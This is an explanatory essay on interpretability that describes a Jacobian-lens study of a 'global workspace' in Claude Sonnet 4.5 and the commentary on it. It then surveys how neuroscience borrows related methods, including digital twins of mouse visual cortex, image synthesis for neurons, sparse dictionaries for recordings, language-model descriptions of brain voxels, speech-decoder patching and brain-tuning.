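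They found these with a tool that they call the *Jacobian lens*. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_{final,t'}$ those at the last layer for the same or a later token. For each layer they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

averaged over positions in a thousand prompts. This is the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the last layer, now or later in the text. Multiplying $J_\ell h_\ell$ (after a rescaling step) by the weights that normally turn the last layer into output gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores show which words the activations dispose the model to write at some point. The averaging removes effects that occur only in one particular context.

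Each word thus has a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

In one test of reasoning, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the trivial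 explanation that the direction for "ant" contained a little of "6".

The researchers also built representations of concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder:

| | Reporting a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance inside the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when exchanging the part inside | 59% | 61% |
| Success when exchanging the remainder | 5% | 28% |

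A report counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and a question counted as a success if the matching answer ranked first. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space. The result for reports is less surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes.

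**Routine processing.** The theory predicts that well-practised operations don't need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the exchange | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
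| Say whether the language changes partway, after an insertion in French | Yes | Yes |

Each of the four tasks requires information about the language, but only the first two depended on the J-space. The contrast was even clearer for the length of a line of text. No numbers appeared in the lens when the model only had to place line breaks. They appeared when it had to give the length, and swapping them then changed its answer.

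**Broad ablation.** Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, grammar judgements and sentiment classification barely fell. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, which fits the idea that it was storing intermediate results in the text instead.

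### Is it really a workspace?

It is not obvious why translation should need a workspace when an exam question doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the division doesn't always match intuition, and suggest that a model's automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space. With that definition, the prediction about automatic tasks could never fail. The Spanish passage is better evidence than the broad ablation, because the information stays the same and only its use changes.

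Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give three separate assessments that Anthropic had invited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neural version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

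- The model has some representations that it can report and use flexibly.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has.
- The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them, as the theory says of the brain.

Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong and for the second suggestive. The directions might have little in common except that the lens found them all. Gurnee and colleagues showed that these directions influence unusually many later parts of the network. But the lens selects directions with a large effect on output, so one would expect this result even if each direction affected the output by a separate route. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that they did not find the clearly separated modules that would support the third claim.

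The brain's workspace also uses loops to sustain its contents. Dehaene and Naccache see two partial substitutes for these loops in a transformer. Successive layers can act like successive moments, and the model takes the text it has already written as input.

They also asked about *ignition*. When a stimulus is close to the threshold of awareness, the brain either responds with a sudden, widespread and lasting burst of activity or hardly responds at all. To look for an equivalent, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

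$$(1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

In the early layers, the activations moved smoothly from country B to country A as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. From 38% of the way through the network, roughly where meaningful words first appear in the lens, they jumped from one to the other. The theory predicts this jump, but it is not specific to a workspace. It occurred in the activations as a whole, although it developed somewhat sooner in the J-space, and any network that sorts its inputs into categories would probably show something similar.

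Another experiment drew on the psychology of self-control. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was asked to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early part of the workspace barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one. Without the theory, few people would have thought to look for representations that a model needs only to avoid saying something.

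Neel Nanda offers an explanation that doesn't require a theory of consciousness. A network that answers a question in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere. If many later circuits may need the concept "basketball", it is efficient to store it in one consistent direction that all of them can read. The model sometimes writes the word later, so a method based on future output, like the lens, should find that direction at least approximately. Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single token and to produce false positives.

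Nanda accepts that the J-space approximates a real working memory, and his team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. The replication is stronger evidence than the praise, given who invited the commentators. Nanda is less convinced by the more detailed claims about the J-space's structure, and he leaves open whether it resembles the workspace in a brain.

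The two accounts differ most clearly over competition. In people, the workspace holds so little that attending to one thing can delay or prevent awareness of another, whereas a store of intermediate results need not be so limited. About 25 word directions are active at once in the J-space, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But many of the 25 are facets of the same idea, and in a later analysis the number of separate ideas was about six across all the layers. When the model had to hold a concept while doing arithmetic, its performance fell only moderately.

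## What can neuroscience borrow from interpretability?

Gurnee and colleagues tested a theory about the human brain by exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside a language model. Nobody can make such an exchange inside a person's head, but neuroscientists can make something like it in a digital twin. The basic route has four steps:

1. Record many neurons while an animal sees a large number of images, and train a network, the twin, to predict their responses.
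2. Study the network with methods that need complete access, such as computing gradients or ablating units.
3. Derive a prediction about the animal.
4. Test the prediction on the animal.

A study that stops after the second step has explained only the network.

### Designing images for chosen neurons

The first use of this route was to find the image that excites a given neuron most. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one stimulus after another. With a twin, a program can compute how the predicted response would change if any pixel became slightly brighter. Let $f_i(I)$ be the predicted response of neuron $i$ to image $I$. The program starts from a random image and repeats

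$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial I}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, with some restrictions on the image. Interpretability researchers use the same technique on image classifiers, as in the study of units that detect curves.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, searched for the images that most excite individual neurons in the primary visual cortex of five mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 natural images once and another 100 ten times. Overnight, the researchers trained a network to predict the neurons' responses and used it to generate images for 150 neurons per mouse. Over the next days, they showed each mouse the images generated for its neurons, using a three-dimensional scan of the tissue to find the same neurons again.

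Textbooks describe neurons in this area as detectors of edges, and the standard model of their preferred stimulus is a *Gabor*, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the sides. Many of the generated images instead contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. The neurons usually preferred them to the alternatives:

| Alternative | Neurons tested | Generated image stronger | Significantly stronger | Alternative significantly stronger |
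|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a linear model of the neuron | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 natural images, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

An imaginary neuron that sees only two pixels shows what a linear model can miss. Each pixel ranges from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the neuron's response is

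$$r = |x_1 - x_2|$$

The neuron responds to contrast between two pixels, whichever is lighter. Brightening the first pixel raises the response in half of all images and lowers it in the other half, so the best linear model gives both pixels a weight of zero and predicts the same response to every image. Starting from (0.3, 0.1), the gradient method brightens the first pixel and darkens the second until it reaches (1, −1), where the response is 2. If it starts from (0.1, 0.3), it ends at (−1, 1), where the response is also 2. A single best image would therefore show only one of the two patterns this neuron responds to.

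Walker and colleagues found that different starting images led to nearly the same result, and inferred that the selected neurons had few obvious alternatives to it. Later work gives a more complicated account. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* divides a neuron's receptive field into a part where the pattern must stay fixed and a part where it can vary. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* reports that the small change that would most increase a cell's response can depend on the image already present, so no single best stimulus can summarise the cell. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses twins of two macaque visual areas to find the *least* exciting images as well as the most exciting ones, for neurons that respond at least a little to most images.

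Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, designed images for V4, an intermediate visual area in macaques. They predicted the activity at each recording site from the internal activations of AlexNet, so only the last step of their model came from brain data. The natural images in the experiment were 640 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*. Some of the designed images pushed a site's activity beyond its natural range. Others were meant to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and Bashivan and colleagues call their success at this unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

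One of the researchers told MIT News, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful." That is true for controlling neurons. Successful control is also good evidence that the models predict well. A program that searches for the highest predicted response tends to find images for which the model overestimates the response, so getting strong responses to those images is a harder test of the model than predicting responses to another set of photographs. However, the success rates apply only to neurons that were easy to model. Walker and colleagues chose their 750 neurons from 37,379 because those neurons responded reliably and the models predicted their responses reasonably well.

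### A twin of the mouse visual cortex

A network trained on one mouse has to learn from scratch what the visual systems of all mice have in common. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang and colleagues avoid this by sharing a large part of the network, the *core*, across mice. The core turns video into features, and a *readout* combines them into a prediction for each neuron. Two smaller parts account for where the mouse is looking, how fast it is running and how wide its pupils are.

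The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas of eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other parts of the model to new mice. With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to reach a median score of 0.65, as a share of the noise ceiling, while networks trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. At a score of 0.65, the model explained only about 42% of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

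The twins were trained only on natural video, but they also predicted responses to five other kinds of stimulus: still photographs, drifting Gabors, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. For the Gabors, a twin with the shared core needed only 16 minutes of video from the new mouse to exceed 0.55.

Wang and colleagues also measured neurons' preferred orientations in both the twin and the animal. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned in the twin, and 7 degrees for the top 43%. Researchers could therefore make such measurements in the twin and save the limited recording time for other experiments. After the animal has died, as in the MICrONS project, they can make these measurements only in the twin.

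The twin also contained some information about anatomy, although it was not trained on any. Each neuron has 512 readout weights, which describe the features it responds to. A simple classifier could use these weights to identify which of four areas a neuron was in 68% of the time (chance was 25%) and which of 11 cell types it belonged to 32% of the time (chance was 9%). A classifier given both depth and readout weights predicted cell type significantly better than one given only depth. This comparison was needed because the cell types lie at different depths and deeper recordings are noisier, which might have explained the cell-type result.

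A companion study, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses to natural videos tend to be connected, even across layers and areas. According to Wang and colleagues, the twin's readout weights helped predict these connections better than the distance between the cells' fibres alone did.

These results are impressive on what neurons respond to and which cells they connect with, but they reveal less about how the cortex computes the responses. The core combines two standard engineering components, and its training doesn't tie any of its units to a particular neuron. The model also covers only excitatory neurons in parts of the visual system, in mice that watched videos without performing a task. A mouse that uses vision to find food might use the same neurons differently.

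### Sparse dictionaries for recordings

Neuroscientists also use sparse coding to take recordings apart. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method called DUNL, which treats a neuron's activity as a sum of brief responses to separate events:

$$r(t) \approx \sum_k \sum_j a_{kj}\,h_k(t - t_{kj})$$

Here $h_k$ is the shape of one kind of response, and $t_{kj}$ and $a_{kj}$ are the time and strength of its $j$-th occurrence. The method learns the shapes and assumes that occurrences are rare.

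Dopamine neurons respond both to how striking an event is (its *salience*) and to how good it is (its *value*). In a hypothetical example, one unit of salience produces 2, 1 and 0 spikes in three successive moments, and one unit of value produces 0, 1 and 2.

| Event | First moment | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience 3, value 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Salience 1, value 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

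The neuron fired the same number of spikes for both events, so spike counts alone cannot distinguish its responses. Principal component analysis, the usual way to simplify such data, takes timing into account but requires its components to be at right angles, and the two response shapes are not. It also treats a response that starts slightly later as a different pattern, which is a problem when an animal behaves freely and events happen at unpredictable times.

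Ba reports that DUNL separated salience from value in the activity of single dopamine neurons on single trials, where older methods capture only broad trends. DUNL also detected responses to whisker touches and distinguished several types of response to random puffs of odour. But a person still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones. For dopamine, an experimenter could partly check this by changing the size of a reward while keeping the cue equally striking, which should change only the value component.

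*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a dictionary to a network trained on recordings instead of to the recordings themselves. The researchers inserted a top-$k$ autoencoder into POYO+, a transformer trained on hundreds of recording sessions from 256 mice. One reason for this approach is that recordings lack anything like a language model's fixed vocabulary. Each mouse has different neurons, so a pattern found in one session has no obvious counterpart in the next, while a shared network represents all the sessions in the same terms.

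The drawback is that this adds another step between the features and the brain, so a feature may reflect how the transformer solves its task rather than how the brain does. Heap and colleagues also found that autoencoders produce easily described features even in networks with random weights. A useful control would be to train a second autoencoder on a copy of the transformer with random weights and keep only the kinds of feature that the copy lacks.

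### Explanations written by a language model

Language models predict brain activity during speech and reading quite well, but a prediction made from thousands of activations doesn't tell anyone what a brain region responds to. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, convert such predictions into short descriptions and then test them:

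1. Three people listen to 20 hours of stories in a scanner. For each voxel, the researchers fit a linear model that predicts the signal from a language model's activations.
2. A program runs the fitted model on a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words and picks those with the highest predicted response.
3. Another language model summarises these phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation".
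4. The language model writes a new story in which each paragraph concentrates on one voxel's description.
5. The same people read the story in the scanner, and the researchers compare each voxel's response to its own paragraph with its response to the others.

The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph; about half would have done so by chance if the descriptions had been worthless. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, roughly a quarter to a half of the largest possible increase, which the researchers estimate was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels.

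The researchers also tested eight larger regions in one participant, and all eight responded as predicted. For example, an area known to respond to pictures of bodies responded to text about body parts. Three of the regions respond to places, and paragraphs written for any one of them also activated the other two. To separate them, the researchers searched for descriptions that would activate one region and not the others:

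| Region | Description that should single it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrosplenial cortex | Location names | Selective response |
| Parahippocampal place area | Unappetizing foods | Selective response |
| Occipital place area | Spatial positioning and directions | All three regions responded |

Place names and directions usually occur together in ordinary stories, but the generated stories could include one without the other. The result for unappetizing foods is strange for an area that responds to scenes, and few people would have thought to test it. It shows only that such text activates this area more than the other two, not that the area's function has anything to do with food.

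Researchers have used similar searches with pictures. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* looks for images that activate two human visual areas together or only one of them, and favours images that compress to a small file, because a simple image makes it easier to see which property matters. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* uses models of eight people's brains to choose the 40 most promising of 72,000 photographs for each region, and reports that activity in the scanner matched the predictions well.

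Antonello and colleagues then looked for unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. They divided it into 582 small candidate regions in one person and 535 in another, and kept those where models built on two different language models agreed. In the first person, 47 of the remaining 73 responded significantly to their descriptions, but in the second only 21 of 128 did. The descriptions included times, measurements, dialogue and one person noticing another, as in "the guard spotted us". Regions with the same description lay in similar places in both people, so they are unlikely to all be due to chance.

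Failing to find a story that distinguishes brain regions can also be informative. Five regions of the "language network" are thought to work alike, and the search found no text that would activate one and suppress the others. As Antonello and colleagues point out, this supports the claim only if the search would have found such a text if one existed. Nobody can be very confident that it would have, because the search had already failed to separate the occipital place area from its neighbours.

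When a description failed, the paragraph usually still matched it and raised the *predicted* response. Antonello and colleagues therefore conclude that the models of the voxels were often wrong, even though they had predicted responses to the original stories well. Voxels responded better to their paragraphs when models built on two different language models agreed about those voxels. Researchers can easily check for this agreement before they scan anyone.

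A successful description can still be too narrow. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but the researchers think the voxel more plausibly responds to social gatherings. They could test this with text about a funeral, or about someone spending a birthday alone. A voxel may also respond to several unrelated things, and this method looks for only one. On Pearl's ladder, the experiment is an intervention on the text. It can establish that a kind of text raises the voxel's response, but not how the brain produces that response.

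### Patching a speech decoder

Some artificial networks decode brain signals into speech, which could help people who cannot speak. Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, applied activation patching to one such decoder. Its data came from electrodes in the brain of one person who spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or only imagined saying them. The decoder has a convolutional layer, which detects brief patterns in the signals, followed by a recurrent network and a linear layer that outputs the sound frequencies at each moment. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and real frequencies.

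| Brain signal given to the decoder | Activations copied from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | None | 0.752 |
| Imagined | None | 0.725 |
| Mouthed | None | 0.569 |
| Imagined | Spoken | 0.954 |
| Mouthed | Spoken | 0.954 |
| Spoken | Imagined | 0.177 |

Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that the decoder does worse on mouthed and imagined speech mainly because of how it organises information, rather than because the brain signals are poorer. The experiment does not support this. They had replaced *all* the activations of a layer, and everything after that layer depends only on those activations. Let $z(x)$ be the layer's activations for brain signal $x$, and let $g$ be the rest of the decoder. The patched output is

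$$g(z(x_{spoken})) = f(x_{spoken})$$

which is just the decoder's ordinary output for spoken speech. The imagined signal no longer plays any part, so it is no surprise that the score is the same whether that signal was imagined or mouthed. The brain signals recorded during speech may simply contain more information, since speaking aloud involves both movement and hearing.

By this argument, the patched score should also equal the ordinary score for spoken speech, but the patched score is 0.954 and the ordinary score is 0.752. Maghsoudi and Mishra do not explain the difference. They may have calculated the two scores on different sentences or with differently trained copies of the decoder. The figures are hard to interpret until someone finds the cause.

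A second experiment has a similar problem. The researchers mixed the activations for two kinds of speech in varying proportions and found that performance changed smoothly. They take this as evidence that the decoder places spoken, mouthed and imagined speech on a continuum. But only a linear layer follows the recurrent network, so mixing two sets of activations at that point always mixes the two outputs in the same proportions.

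Partial patches are more informative. The convolutional layer has 64 channels, and the researchers copied 16 of them from the spoken version of a sentence and filled the rest with activations from an unrelated example. The score was 0.666 with the 16 channels that had seemed most important in earlier tests and 0.564 with a random block of 16, so the chosen channels evidently carry more of the information that later layers use. When the researchers copied from imagined to spoken speech instead, the score was 0.575 for both the chosen and the random channels.

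Even this is a finding about the decoder. An engineer could use it to improve the decoder's training, but it does not show where or how the brain plans speech. To learn that, researchers would have to trace the 16 channels back to particular electrodes, predict the effect of disturbing the brain there with a current, and test the prediction in more than one person.

### Tuning a language model on brain scans

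If a network predicts brain activity for the wrong reason, as when text models predicted activity in the auditory cortex from word length, researchers can also change the network. In *brain-tuning*, they continue to train a language model so that its internal activations more closely fit brain activity recorded during natural tasks, such as listening to an audiobook.

Toneva reports that speech models tuned in this way predict brain activity better for new people and new stories. This is more convincing than a better fit to the recordings used for tuning, which any flexible network could achieve. She also says that the tuned models get better at processing speech in general, that the order in which their layers process speech matches the brain's more closely, and that they use features of speech beyond word length. Some of these features have no name yet, and she suggests examining the models'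 internals to generate hypotheses about the auditory cortex.

But a tuned model could also improve by learning a new shortcut that works for most people and most stories. One way to check is to use Oota and colleagues' control, which removes simple properties of the sound and text. Speech models failed this control in the brain's language regions. If brain-tuning gives a model some of the meaning that those regions represent, the tuned model should pass the control and still predict their activity. A second check would be to tune a copy of the model on brain recordings paired with the wrong passages of the story, which should bring no improvement.

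Toneva says the approach is recent and that a shortage of data is an obstacle, because tuning a large model takes more recordings than most studies provide. Her group is trying to combine smaller datasets from several people. This may work well for what their brains have in common, but a model tuned on an average could miss how any one person processes speech.

### Carrying a mechanism back to the brain

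Most of these methods describe what neurons or regions respond to. *Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes also looking for algorithms that networks and brains share. Researchers can either find a mechanism in a network and use it to form a hypothesis about the brain, or start from a match between a network and a brain area and look for the parts of the network that could be responsible for it. Mineault and colleagues want to use a similar approach for AI by building digital twins of sensory systems, working out what makes them robust, and copying that into artificial systems.

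The two-pixel neuron shows what such a hypothesis would have to survive. At least two circuits compute $|x_1 - x_2|$:

- **Circuit A** has one cell that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and another that computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The neuron adds them.
- **Circuit B** has one cell that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and another that computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The neuron subtracts the second from the first.

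The two circuits give the same response to every possible image. A twin that uses A would therefore predict a brain that uses B perfectly, and would pass any test with designed images. Silencing the second cell separates them:

| | Response to (1, −1) | Response to (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Either circuit, intact | 2 | 2 |
| Circuit A without its second cell | 2 | 0 |
| Circuit B without its second cell | 1 | 1 |

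Before testing a mechanism in the animal, researchers could train several twins with different designs and random seeds. If some use A and others B, the recordings don't favour either, and one twin's mechanism is only a guess about the brain. If all of them use A, the guess is better, though the training method might favour A for reasons unrelated to brains. Researchers could then look in the animal for cells that respond like A's two inner cells. If they exist, silencing one kind should abolish the neuron's response to one of the images and leave its response to the other intact. A is wrong if the recordings cover the cells that feed the neuron and include no such cells, or if silencing one kind weakens both responses equally.

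Such experiments are becoming possible. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes one on illusory contours, which are edges that people and animals perceive where none are drawn. The researchers identified neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex that respond to such contours, and used patterned light to activate them while the mouse saw no image. The surrounding network then completed the pattern of activity that normally represents the contour. Activating neurons that respond to the real line segments did not complete this pattern in the same layer, but it did produce a representation of the contour in higher visual areas.

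This comes close to activation patching, since the researchers wrote part of a pattern into the network and observed how the rest responded. But they could only stimulate the chosen cells, not set a whole layer to exact values, and a brain keeps reacting during the experiment and contains many unrecorded cells. In the example, an experimenter who had found only one of the two inner cells of circuit A could confirm half of the mechanism. If neither cell was recorded, the twin might still predict the neuron's responses perfectly, but the experimenter would not know which cells to silence.
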